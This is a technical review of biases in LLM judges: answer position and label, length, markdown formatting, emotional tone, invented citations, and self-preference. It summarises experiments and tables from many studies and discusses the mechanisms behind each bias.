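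They tested this by training small attention-only networks to find the item in a list that matched a query and return its label. Although the matching item was equally likely to be anywhere in the list during training, deeper networks favored early positions more. RoPE and especially the explicit distance penalty weakened this effect. Because the researchers varied depth and encoding themselves, this is causal evidence, but about networks much simpler than any judge. *Lost in the Middle* (2025) reports a similar contrast on a list-recall task, where a recurrent network that reads from left to right strongly favored the start of the list, while T5, whose encoder reads in both directions, did not.

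The table's last row includes residual connections, which real transformers have but the attention-only theory leaves out. They carry a token's previous vector into the next layer. With half of each vector carried over, the first answer's advantage is much smaller, and the middle of the text has the least influence. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga et al., 2026) shows that with these connections a collapse onto the first token is no longer inevitable, and that networks of finite depth often have such U-shaped profiles. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) reports the same shape in untrained GPT-2 and Qwen2 models with random weights, and finds that it persists through pretraining.

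### Influence is not preference

These results show how much each part of the prompt affects the output, but not which answer a judge will prefer, because a judge influenced more by the first answer is also influenced more by that answer's mistakes.

Models with the same basic design can favor different positions. Wang and colleagues tested judges on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with a known better answer. Qwen1.5-4B strongly favored the second answer, picking the better one in 29.5% of pairs when it came first and 76.6% when it came second. Qwen1.5-110B, a causal transformer from the same family, favored the first answer, picking the better one in 87.2% of pairs when it came first and 75.7% when it came second. The position biases that Norman and colleagues measured also vary too much for a shared architecture alone to explain them.

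A model can have position bias without a causal mask. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found position bias in every reward model it tested, mostly towards the first option. The exception was a model based on DeBERTa, which had an extreme bias towards the last. DeBERTa's attention runs in both directions, with no causal mask, so its bias must come from position encoding and from what the model learned to do with it.

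### Rewiring the attention between two answers

The most direct test of the mechanism is to change it and see whether the bias disappears. Wang and colleagues do this with a method called PINE, which needs no further training. For a pair of answers it works as follows:

1. Tokens in each answer may draw on the whole of the other answer. Within an answer, attention stays causal, so word order still matters.
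2. The model computes how strongly a token attends to each answer when position encoding is switched off, and averages over the answer's length.
3. It then assigns new positions, placing the answer with the higher score closer to the token that is drawing on it. When an answer's own tokens do the drawing, that answer counts as the last one.

The model applies these steps in every layer, so nothing it computes depends on the original order, and it returns the same verdict after a swap. The averaging in step 2 matters because when the researchers summed the attention instead, length bias replaced position bias.

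The effect on accuracy is harder to interpret. The table shows results on RewardBench's reasoning pairs, in percent. The average of the two fixed orders is calculated from the reported scores.

| Judge | Better answer first | Better answer second | Average | Reported random order | PINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 80.3 | 66.0 | 73.2 | 65.3 | 73.4 |
| Llama-3-70B | 87.8 | 80.3 | 84.1 | 78.9 | 87.6 |
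| Qwen1.5-4B | 42.8 | 62.3 | 52.6 | 54.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 83.0 | 68.7 | 75.9 | 68.2 | 69.0 |
| Qwen1.5-110B | 90.0 | 73.0 | 81.5 | 78.0 | 86.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 93.7 | 76.0 | 84.9 | 85.5 | 91.3 |

Wang and colleagues compare PINE with the random order and report gains of 8 to 10 points in most cases. But a random mixture of two orders should score close to their average, and for four of the nine models tested, the random-order score is lower than the score for either order. The paper doesn't explain this. Compared with the average of the two orders, PINE gains about 3.5 points on reasoning pairs across the nine models and less than 1 point on the full benchmark. Llama-3-8B gains almost nothing, and Qwen1.5-72B loses about 7 points on reasoning. With PINE, some judges also became worse at following instructions and answered the user's question instead of comparing the answers.

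PINE establishes that order affects the verdict only through the mask and the position encoding. This is close to true by construction, since a model with no information about order can't respond to it, and it doesn't explain why a particular judge favors one position. A cruder intervention stops the second answer from drawing on the first. In Llama-3-8B, this reversed the bias on reasoning pairs, with accuracy becoming 43.7% when the better answer came first and 66.7% when it came second. In Qwen1.5-7B, it widened the existing bias towards the first answer from 8 points to 17. The connection between the two answers therefore seems to affect position bias differently in different judges.

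Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, searched 41 open-weight judges for the components that cause position bias. A layer usually has several attention heads, each of which computes its own set of attention weights. Switching off the heads most involved in position bias reduced it by 33% to 54%, compared with about 3% for randomly chosen heads. Switching off heads chosen on one benchmark reduced the bias by 51% on others, so these heads aren't specific to one dataset. A large part of the bias remained, so other components must also contribute to it.

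They also compare intervention, in which components are removed, with a common shortcut that only estimates each component's direct contribution to the output. The two methods' rankings of components had a correlation of only 0.31, because most of the biased effect passed through later components. A head that appears important under the shortcut may have little to do with the bias.

### Is it the place or the label?

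Most judging prompts label the first answer "Answer A". A judge that seems to favor the first position may therefore only be favoring the letter. Swapping the answers can't separate the two effects, because whichever answer moves to the front also becomes A. Claude-v1's bias reversed when researchers renamed the assistants, which was an early sign that labels matter.

Separating them takes four prompts. Li, Chu and colleagues (2024), in *CalibraEval*, describe the full design, in which the order and the labels change independently. In terms of the choice model, let q be the quality of answer x minus that of answer y, b the lean towards the first place and a the lean towards the label "A":

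| Prompt | Log-odds of choosing x |
|---|---|
| 1. x first as A, y second as B | q + b + a |
| 2. y first as B, x second as A | q − b + a |
| 3. y first as A, x second as B | q − b − a |
| 4. x first as B, y second as A | q + b − a |

An ordinary swap uses only prompts 1 and 3, so it recovers the sum b + a but not the separate values. Using all four prompts gives b = (1 + 4 − 2 − 3)/4 and a = (1 + 2 − 3 − 4)/4, where each prompt number stands for the log-odds of choosing x under that prompt. A judge with b = 1 and a = −1 would show no bias in an ordinary swap because the two effects cancel, but with two equally good answers it would choose x about 12% of the time under prompt 2 and 88% under prompt 4.

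*Your LLM Judge may be biased*, a forum post, applies a version of this design to Llama 2 7B chat and finds that the model favored the label (B), whichever word it was attached to and wherever it was listed. The researchers asked the model whether excerpts from film reviews were "(A) Negative" or "(B) Positive". It classified 100% of the positive excerpts correctly but only 15% of the negative ones. To check whether it favored positive answers, they swapped the words, and the model switched to "(B) Negative". To check whether it favored the last option, they listed (B) above (A), and the model still chose (B).

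Replacing the labels with "(P) Positive" and "(N) Negative" changed the two accuracies to 75% and 96%. Since half the excerpts were positive, overall accuracy rose from about 58% to 86%. The original labels clearly caused most of the errors, though P and N may also have helped because they are the initials of the right words. The researchers took the model's answers from its scores for "A" and "B" as the next token. *Look at the Text* (2024) cautions that this method can be unreliable for models that reply in full sentences.

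Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), a different group from the one behind MT-bench, studied the same question in 20 models in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*. They calculated accuracy separately for questions whose right answer was A, B, C or D, then took the standard deviation of the four figures, which is zero for a model that favors no option. For GPT-3.5 on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, the standard deviation was 5.5 points. Shuffling the letters among the options barely changed it, to 5.1. Removing the letters and having the model write out its chosen option reduced it to 1.0.

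They conclude that labels are a primary cause of the bias. But removing the letters also changes how the model answers, so the labels may not account for the whole drop. The remaining bias, which they attribute to position, was irregular, slight in LLaMA-13B but pronounced in LLaMA-30B. In Llama 2 13B and 70B, the bias on two of the three tests grew slightly without letters, which would happen if the label and position biases had partly cancelled out.

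These results come from multiple-choice questions, and the balance between label bias and position bias may differ in judging. Li and colleagues corrected judges for label swaps alone, for position swaps alone, and for both. On RewardBench, the corresponding standard deviation for ChatGPT fell from 16.8 to 10.3 with the label correction, 8.6 with the position correction and 5.5 with both. For Qwen-72B, the label correction did slightly better than the position correction. Both biases seem to contribute, but each correction adjusts the same label probabilities, so the figures don't show how much each bias contributes separately.

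Padolsey tested eight models for the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organization, and reports in *LLM Judges Are Unreliable* that they chose "Response B" about 61% of the time. Changing the wording or the label style, for instance to "(A)/(B)", could shift this preference by 5 to 10 points or more. Neutral labels such as "ID_123" reduced it by 4 to 7 points but often didn't eliminate it. The remaining preference could be for the second position, although the essay doesn't report the four-way test that would confirm this. With "(A)/(B)" labels, an instruction to avoid position bias raised the preference for the second option by more than 5 points.

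The reason a model would favor a letter at all is less clear. Readers of the Llama 2 post suggested that B is the right answer more often in the tests that models learn from. Zheng and colleagues considered a similar explanation and found little support for it, because models in the same family, trained on the same data, favored different letters. Another possible explanation comes from *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026), which found that networks with random weights already strongly prefer certain tokens and that traces of these preferences survive training. This would fit the differences between models in the same family, but the link to answer labels is a conjecture.

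### What training adds

Pretrained models already show the bias, and further training can change its direction. The multiple-choice study allows two comparisons between a pretrained model and its fine-tuned version. The table shows percentage accuracy on MMLU when the right answer is always in the same position.

| Model | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-40B, pretrained | 46.3 | 45.2 | 64.8 | 47.9 |
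| Falcon-40B, instruction-tuned | 38.3 | 38.9 | 55.7 | 69.1 |
| LLaMA-30B, pretrained | 68.2 | 54.1 | 50.1 | 41.2 |
| Vicuna-33B, fine-tuned from LLaMA | 59.5 | 58.6 | 65.8 | 44.8 |

After instruction tuning, Falcon's bias moved from option C to option D and grew, with the gap between its best and worst positions rising from 20 to 31 points. LLaMA's moved from A to C and shrank from 27 points to 21. In these two pairs, then, instruction tuning had no consistent effect on the size of the bias. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023) likewise found no clear effect of instruction tuning on survey questions. Llama 2 models further trained on human feedback were less sensitive to changes known to bias people, but often more sensitive to other changes in the prompt.

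The content of the training examples also affects which positions a model favors. Wu and colleagues' small networks learned to favor both ends of a list when the right item was always at one end or the other during training. In *Strengthened Symbol Binding Makes Large Language Models Reliable Multiple-Choice Selectors* (2024), Llama 2 13B came to favor B after fine-tuning on one set of questions and to avoid B after fine-tuning on another. Small amounts of data can also remove a preference. In *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025), Llama 2's preference for option C on bar-exam questions had nearly disappeared after about 75 to 125 training samples.

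The same seems to hold for models trained as judges. *Writing-Zero* (2025) fine-tuned a judge that at first favored the second answer, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet favored the first answer 60% of the time. During later reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, the fine-tuned judge's preference moved towards an even split. Training a model as a judge doesn't guarantee that it will treat both positions equally. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested RRM-7B, a reward model, on an instruction-following benchmark, and its score ranged from 29.6 to 75.8 depending on the order of the answers. The paper's own judge, trained with the answers in random order, was stable. The two judges also differ in other ways, so the comparison can't establish that random ordering caused the stability.

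## Do judges reward length, formatting and tone over content?

Length, formatting and tone are harder to isolate than position, because an edit to any of them can also change how useful an answer is. Most tests use rewrites meant to change only an answer's presentation, so they are less reliable when a rewrite also changes the content.

### Padding an answer

Zheng and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in 2023. They took 23 chatbot answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase the list without adding any information, and inserted the rephrased items before the originals, so that a five-item list became a ten-item list with every point repeated. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version in 21 of 23 cases (91.3%), and GPT-4 did so in 2 (8.7%).

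Repeating a list adds nothing for the reader, so a judge that prefers the padded version is wrong. But a judge can pass this test and still favor less obvious wordiness. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in GPT-4o-mini in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*. The model penalized obvious filler, but when two answers made the same statements and one added an authoritative-sounding but empty clause to each statement, it chose the answer with the added clauses every time.

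Soumik tested this subtler padding on 50 pairs. Gemini 2.5 Flash, told to elaborate without adding facts, expanded the answers from an average of 64 words to 178. The table shows each judge's signed score for the longer answer, where +1 means the judge always chose it. The last column comes from the 25 pairs described earlier, where the shorter answer is the longer one cut off partway.

| Judge | Score for the longer answer, padded pairs | Chose the complete answer, truncated pairs |
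|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 100% |

With 50 pairs, a score could be off by up to 0.28 either way. Even allowing for that error, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly favored the longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4's slight preference for the shorter ones could be chance.

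The pairs also have two flaws. The longer answer came first in 34 of the 50, and Soumik did not run the pairs in the opposite order. If Gemini 2.5 Flash's lean in the 2026 audit was towards the first answer, it would account for about 0.09 of the model's +0.24. Some of the "expansions" were also shorter than the originals. Soumik counted whichever text was longer as the target, so a judge that chose the target in those pairs was not choosing padding. Neither flaw seems large enough to explain a score of +0.40.

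The truncated pairs help to answer the objection that longer answers are simply better, but only when compared with the padded pairs. A judge that chose by length alone would also pick the complete answer over the truncated one every time. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 almost always chose the longer answer when it contained more content, but had no reliable preference for it when it only used more words. Gemini 2.5 Pro favored the longer answer in both cases, but it didn't choose by length alone, or its score on the padded pairs would be close to +1.

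These scores also depend on the prompt. When Soumik asked for a step-by-step analysis before the verdict, GPT-4o's score rose to +0.26.

### Cheap judges and frontier judges

Xu and colleagues measured length bias in fifteen judges using answers whose quality they controlled. Each answer gave an overview of the Moon in six statements drawn from a bank of true and false ones, and its quality was the number of true statements minus the number of false ones. Half the answers were terse, and the other half had an empty clause added to every statement. This padding was almost unrelated to accuracy, so there was no good reason for a judge to favor it.

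A pool contained 30 answers, five of them fully accurate. The judge compared every pair in both orders, for a total of 870 comparisons, and each time picked the answer it considered more accurate and complete. The researchers then fitted a version of the choice model from the start of this report, in which the length coefficient corresponds to s. The last column below shows how many of the five fully accurate answers ranked in the top five based on the judge's uncorrected verdicts.

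| Judge | Pools | Length coefficient | Share of the five best found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10 | +1.78 | 50% |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B | 10 | +1.45 | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 3 | +1.32 | 60% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 5 | +1.00 | 80% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | +0.98 | 56% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 3 | +0.63 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | +0.46 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2 | +0.44 | 100% |
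| GPT-4.1 | 3 | +0.38 | 100% |
| Phi-4 | 10 | +0.34 | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | +0.22 | 100% |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 | +0.14 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 | +0.05 | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 | −0.50 | 93% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 5 | −0.98 | 12% |

Taken at face value, a coefficient of 1.78 means that a judge picks an elaborated answer over an equally accurate terse one 86% of the time. GPT-4o-mini's coefficient of 0.98 implies 73%, yet it chose the elaborated answer in every direct test with equal content. The coefficients are therefore better for comparing judges than for predicting verdicts. Xu and colleagues give a similar warning, because the fit has to assume that quality and style are unrelated.

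They conclude that length bias is strong in cheap judges and absent in frontier models, the most capable ones. The claim about cheap judges is well supported, although price doesn't reliably predict the bias. Phi-4, a small open model, has a modest length coefficient, and Claude Haiku 4.5 tends to prefer terse answers. The bias also isn't limited to answers about the Moon, since Llama 3.1 8B had a length coefficient of +1.74 on answers about Python and algorithms.

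Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 have positive coefficients, so "absent" is too strong for the frontier judges. They still found all five of the best answers, because a false statement about the Moon hurt an answer more than a few empty clauses helped it. Models this capable know these facts, and the experiment doesn't show how they would judge answers whose accuracy they struggled to assess, which is where the order of the answers matters most.

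The frontier results also come from one to three pools per judge. Gemini 2.5 Pro's coefficient comes from a single pool and is equivalent to a signed score of about +0.11. This is well below the +0.40 that Soumik measured on pairs with no intended difference in quality.

Norman and colleagues found almost no length bias on MT-bench, even in GPT-4o-mini, possibly because ordinary answer pairs can hide this kind of bias.

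### The same content in markdown and in prose

Soumik tested formatting with the same method. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the same content in markdown and in plain prose for each of 50 questions, and each judge compared the two versions in both orders. A positive score means the judge preferred markdown.

| Topic | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4 | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
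| Math and reasoning | +1.00 | +0.95 | +1.00 | +0.25 | +0.35 |
| Coding | +0.85 | +0.85 | +0.90 | +0.40 | −0.15 |
| Factual questions | +0.90 | +0.80 | +1.00 | +0.70 | +0.40 |
| Following instructions | +0.80 | +0.60 | +0.50 | +0.55 | +0.35 |
| Creative writing | +0.25 | +0.40 | 0.00 | +0.10 | −0.45 |
| **All topics** | **+0.76** | **+0.72** | **+0.68** | **+0.40** | **+0.10** |

Four of the five judges had a strong overall preference for markdown. This preference was larger than any preference for length in the two Gemini models and Claude Sonnet 4, and the two were about equal in Llama 3.3 70B. GPT-4o moderately preferred markdown on factual questions and prose in creative writing, so its average was almost neutral.

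The differences between topics suggest that the judges may be responding to how useful the formatting is. Headings and lists make a calculation easier to follow, but a short story rarely needs them. However, each topic has only ten questions, and the human check was too small to show whether readers' preferences vary in the same way.

The two annotators, one of whom was Soumik, preferred markdown 57% of the time, equivalent to a signed score of +0.13. They agreed with each other on only 53% of pairs, which is close to chance. On the same pairs, GPT-4o also scored +0.13, while the other four judges scored between +0.66 and +0.94.

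The percentages given earlier understate the gap between Llama 3.3 70B and the human readers. The model chose markdown on 73% of these pairs, but it called most of the others a tie. When it chose a winner, it chose markdown about 96% of the time.

The gap between judge and readers is clearest for the two Gemini models. It is less certain how far the gap generalizes, because one author built the test, one model wrote every answer, and the judges, from spring 2025, have since been superseded. Xu and colleagues provide some independent support, since GPT-4o-mini chose the markdown version in 100% of their pairs with equal content.

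### Confidence, emotion and borrowed authority

An answer can also gain credibility from its tone or from a reference that the judge cannot check. In *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested people and LLMs for authority bias and for "beauty bias", a preference for attractive presentation. They altered answers, sometimes by adding fabricated citations, and checked whether the verdicts changed, so they did not have to decide which verdict was correct. Both people and LLMs were vulnerable, to varying degrees, so human verdicts are not a neutral baseline for these features.

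Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, automated this kind of test in a framework called CALM. An LLM edits one of two answers and leaves the question and the other answer unchanged. To test the effects of length and emotional tone, they used 500 math and science questions, each with a good and a weaker answer written by GPT-4-Turbo. To test the effect of authority, they added an invented citation to one answer in each of 150 pairs from preference datasets. The edits were supposed to preserve each answer's meaning and correctness.

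CALM also accounts for noise in the judge's verdicts. The robustness rate is the share of verdicts that stay the same after the edit, and the consistency rate is the share that stay the same when the judge evaluates the unedited pair again. The table shows the difference between the two in percentage points, which estimates the share of verdicts that changed because of the edit.

| Judge | Longer answer | Emotional tone | Invented citation |
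|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 10 | 19 | 24 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 8 | 34 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 2 | 30 | 14 |
| GLM-4 | 8 | 29 | 9 |
| Claude 3.5 | 5 | 34 | 5 |
| Qwen2-72B | 11 | 34 | 13 |

Emotional tone had the largest effect on every judge except ChatGPT, and it mostly counted against an answer. Judges became less accurate when the better answer was emotional and tended to become more accurate when the weaker answer was. A cheerful tone did the least damage and a fearful one the most.

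It isn't clear that marking down emotional answers is a bias. One of Ye and colleagues' examples rewrites a comparison of two decimals as a lament about the cruelty of reality, and a person who wanted help with arithmetic might reasonably mark that down. CALM uses no human raters by design, so it can't show whether people would do the same.

The citation result is easier to interpret, since an invented source adds nothing to an answer. Book references and quotations influenced the judges more than web addresses did. With only 150 pairs, the smallest effects, for GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3.5, could be due to chance. Length had a modest effect, but in this test the padding had to overcome a real difference in quality.

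*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests presentation against quality, using pairs in which people had labeled one answer as better. Gemini 2.0 Flash removed a presentation feature from the better answer and added it to the worse one. Gemini 2.5 Pro then compared the edited answers, and the researchers kept only the pairs on which it still agreed with the human label. The table shows, for some of their 18 judges, the percentage of originally correct verdicts that became wrong after the edit.

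| Judge | Length | Formatting | Authority | Confident tone | Emotional tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2 | 22.1 | 3.1 | 5.9 | 5.5 |
| Kimi K2 | 13.0 | 12.2 | 5.8 | 9.0 | 3.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 15.5 | 20.4 | 3.6 | 6.3 | 4.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.5 | 17.6 | 10.6 | 11.6 | 6.7 |
| o4-mini | 30.5 | 13.7 | 5.6 | 10.3 | 8.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.2 | 22.4 | 12.9 | 17.7 | 10.6 |
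| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 66.0 | 41.1 | 28.2 | 35.3 | 22.3 |

Length and formatting changed more verdicts than authority or tone for all of these judges. Confident wording and citations had fairly little effect on capable judges, but o4-mini reversed 30.5% of its correct verdicts when length favored the worse answer.

The low figures probably include a lot of noise. Any judge whose verdicts sometimes vary will turn some correct verdicts into wrong ones, so it helps to count changes from wrong to right too. Across all twelve kinds of edit in the benchmark, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's verdicts went from right to wrong 384 times and from wrong to right 291 times. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the counts were 1,087 and 118. Most of Claude's changes therefore cancel out, while the large majority of GPT-3.5-Turbo's follow the added feature.

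The screening step may also hide part of the formatting effect. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the strongest preference for markdown in Soumik's test, and the researchers dropped any pair on which formatting misled it. Formatting may therefore be less persuasive than usual in the remaining pairs.

These experiments all used pairs or compared scores between two answers. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026), by a different group from the fifteen-judge study, looked at pointwise scores from 1 to 10. Some of its additions left the body of the answer unchanged, such as a note that 92% of reviewers had found it helpful or that 87% had found it unhelpful. Others inserted a citation, a few scholarly terms or some transitional phrases. In a human evaluation, the length and tone rewrites preserved the answers' rated quality.

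Unfavorable additions lowered scores by more than favorable ones raised them. The researchers also found a consistent difference between a judge's internal vectors for biased and unbiased inputs. Adding this difference while the judge read an unbiased answer reproduced the biased score, and subtracting it while the judge read a biased answer restored the original score. Random changes of the same size to the vectors had about a tenth of the effect, so the scores probably didn't move only because the edits disturbed the judge.

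### Citations in scientific answers

Real citations are a harder case than invented ones, because they let readers check what an answer says. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) compared how people and LLM judges respond to them. It used 12,249 comparisons from SciArena, where researchers chose between two answers to a scientific question, and 169 from ResearchQA, where annotators with PhDs did the same for similar questions. Four open models judged the same pairs in both orders. Only the people could open the cited sources.

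For this comparison, Hou and colleagues used regression, rather than editing the answers, to separate the influence of citations from that of length and of content missing from the other answer. The table shows how many percentage points a one-standard-deviation increase in a feature adds to an answer's chance of winning. A dash means no significant effect.

| Feature | People | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 30B | Skywork-Critic 70B |
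|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciArena: more varied sources | +1.8 | +7.5 | +5.2 | +6.2 | +7.0 |
| SciArena: more citations | −3.5 | −2.1 | – | – | −12.8 |
| ResearchQA: more varied sources | +11.7 | +7.8 | +8.8 | – | – |
| ResearchQA: more citations | −6.5 | – | – | – | – |
| ResearchQA: citations that don't match the reference list | −10.1 | – | – | – | – |
| ResearchQA: longer answer | +21.4 | +9.1 | +11.2 | +5.9 | – |

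On SciArena, the judges valued a varied set of sources about three to four times as much as people did. But neither group simply rewarded more citations, and Skywork-Critic, a model trained to evaluate text, strongly disfavored them. People penalized answers whose citations did not match their reference lists, while none of the judges did so significantly. A mismatch can be a sign of an invented source, so the judges seem to have missed a defect rather than favored citations.

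Compared with human preferences, the same LLM judges reward length too much on SciArena and too little on ResearchQA. On SciArena, length had no significant effect on people's choices, but most of the judges favored longer answers. On ResearchQA, people favored longer answers more strongly than any judge did. The datasets have different annotators, answers and methods of collecting votes, so it is not yet clear why people's preferences differed. All of these results are correlations, and an unmeasured feature of the longer answers could explain some of them.

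Hou and colleagues then ran a direct experiment on ResearchQA, altering one answer's reference list and leaving its text unchanged. Wrong publication years, future years or scrambled words in the titles reduced the judges' preference for that answer by 5.9 to 20.1 points. The judges were therefore reading the references, but they may not have been assessing them. Random past years reduced the preference more than future years did, although a future year is more obviously wrong. Giving each title another paper's web address, which makes the references useless to a reader, reduced it by only 2.0 to 4.0 points.

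### People and judges on the same edited pairs

Detail, lists and references often help readers, so a judge that favors them may simply match reasonable human preferences. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested this by having people and model judges compare the same pairs of edited answers. To make each pair, an LLM rewrote an answer to exaggerate one feature, then rewrote the result to tone that feature down again. Because both answers in a pair were rewrites, side effects of the rewriting should largely cancel out. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and their majority vote determined the human preference. The model judges were four reward models and three prompted LLMs: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

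People also preferred lists. The models chose the list version in 89.5% of pairs, and the reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15%. If the 89.5% figure also holds for the reward models, the human majority chose the list in at least about three-quarters of pairs.

The majority vote may explain part of the gap between this result and the 57% in Soumik's human check, because it exaggerates a modest preference. If each of three people independently chose the list 67% of the time, the majority would choose it about 75% of the time, and 67% is within the margin of error of Soumik's estimate. Together, the two studies suggest that readers moderately prefer structured answers and that many judges share this preference more strongly.

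People liked other features much less. The reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half the pairs that tested jargon or vagueness. The prompted judges chose the answer that flattered the user in about 75% to 85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people. They also differed most from people on vagueness and length. A preference for vague answers is hard to defend as helpful to readers, particularly because most of the vagueness questions were scientific and needed a specific reply.

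Whether a preference for length leads to wrong verdicts depends on the answers in the test. On SummEval, longer summaries tended to get higher human scores, so favoring them was often right. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini chose longer answers too often in one part of LLMBar, a benchmark of 419 answer pairs with human-checked labels, but not in another. On the natural pairs, it chose the longer answer 55% of the time, and the longer answer was better 56% of the time, so a check on these pairs alone would have shown no length bias. In one of the adversarial subsets, where the worse answer is superficially attractive, the longer answer was better in only 13% of pairs, but GPT-4o-mini chose it in 40%.

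## Do judges prefer text that resembles their own?

When a judge favors its own answers, the cause may be a style bias. An LLM writes by choosing words that it finds probable. If it also prefers probable wording as a judge, it will tend to favor its own answers, along with anyone else's that read the same way. The usual measure of how unexpected a text is to a model is perplexity. For a text of T tokens:

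**perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × sum of ln p(token))**

Here p(token) is the probability the model assigned to each token, given everything before it. If every token had a probability of 1/4, the perplexity would be 4, as if the model were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Familiar text has low perplexity. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) states a strong form of the idea, that judges in effect treat likelihood as quality.

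Familiarity has two rivals as an explanation. The judge may recognize its own text and favor it for that reason, or its answer may simply be better. The three explanations make different predictions:

| Test | Recognition | Familiarity | Better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge's answer against another model's, with equal quality and equal perplexity | Favors its own | No preference | No preference |
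| Two other models' answers of equal quality, one with lower perplexity | No preference | Favors the low-perplexity answer | No preference |
| The same answer, labeled as the judge's own or as another model's | Score follows the label | No difference | No difference |

The ideal experiment would hold quality fixed, vary authorship and perplexity independently, and check which one affects the judge's verdict. Each existing study does part of this.

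### Recognizing its own summaries

The explanation that LLM judges favor their own text because they recognize it goes back to Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B summarize news articles from the XSUM and CNN/DailyMail datasets. They then showed each model its own summary alongside one by another model or a person, and asked in separate prompts which was better and which it had written. GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. Fine-tuning on 500 examples raised the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 above 90%. The better a model recognized its own summaries, the more strongly it preferred them.

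This correlation doesn't show that recognition causes the preference. The researchers also fine-tuned models on unrelated tasks, such as picking the summary with more vowels, and these models fell on the same line. They take this as evidence that the correlation isn't a side effect of fine-tuning, but a common cause could also explain it. For example, fine-tuning for recognition made the models more confident in their choices, which could strengthen both scores without one causing the other.

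Panickssery and colleagues didn't compare the summaries with human ratings, so they had only indirect evidence that the preference was undeserved. Suppose GPT-4 prefers its own summary to GPT-3.5's on 70% of articles. If GPT-3.5 agreed about quality, it would prefer its own on the other 30%, and the two figures would add up to 100%. The actual figures added up to more, so on some articles each model preferred its own summary, which quality alone can't explain.

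### Familiar wording

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) proposed the perplexity explanation in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*. They first compared eight judges with human votes from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer to another model's, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other answer. This difference was 52 percentage points for GPT-4, the largest of the eight judges, and negative for three others.

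This measure can make an unbiased judge look biased if its own answers are usually better. People chose GPT-4's answer in 88% of these pairs. Suppose GPT-4's answer was better in 95% of them, and voters picked the better answer 90% of the time. Many of the votes against GPT-4 would then be mistakes. A perfect judge would agree with 99% of the votes for GPT-4 and 32% of the votes against it, so it would score 0.67 despite having no bias.

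For the perplexity test, the researchers grouped pairs by the difference in perplexity between the two answers and compared each judge's choices with people's in each group. Four of the six models they could test favored low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did. At a given perplexity difference, these four chose an answer about as often when they had written it as when another model had. This result matches the familiarity prediction in the first row of the table and counts against recognition.

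However, all six were small open models from 2023. GPT-4, which had the largest self-preference score, wasn't among them because its perplexities were unavailable. A follow-up found that Llama 2 and Llama 3 models also responded to perplexity more than people did, but it had no human votes on these models' own answers. The researchers also didn't change an answer's perplexity to see whether the verdict changed, so some other feature of predictable text could be responsible.

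### When the judge's own answer is wrong

A judge may prefer its own answers because they are better, which is easier to test on tasks where a program can check the answers. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used such tasks and found that stronger models preferred their own answers more, largely because those answers were more often right. Undeserved self-preference persisted particularly on questions the judge answered poorly.

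Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had judges check answers against yes-or-no criteria, such as whether a text contained no commas or a program passed a given test. They looked only at cases where the answer failed the criterion. For each judge, they divided the rate at which it wrongly passed its own failures by the rate at which it wrongly passed those of unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

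On programming problems, GPT-5 as a judge passed 38.0% of its own failures and 1.9% of other models', a ratio of 20. Part of the gap is because strong models tend to fail on tests that are hard to judge. On tests that both GPT-5 and a comparison model had failed, the ratio was still between 5 and 12, depending on the comparison model. The effect was much weaker on simple instructions like the comma rule, where only two of twelve judges had ratios clearly above 1.

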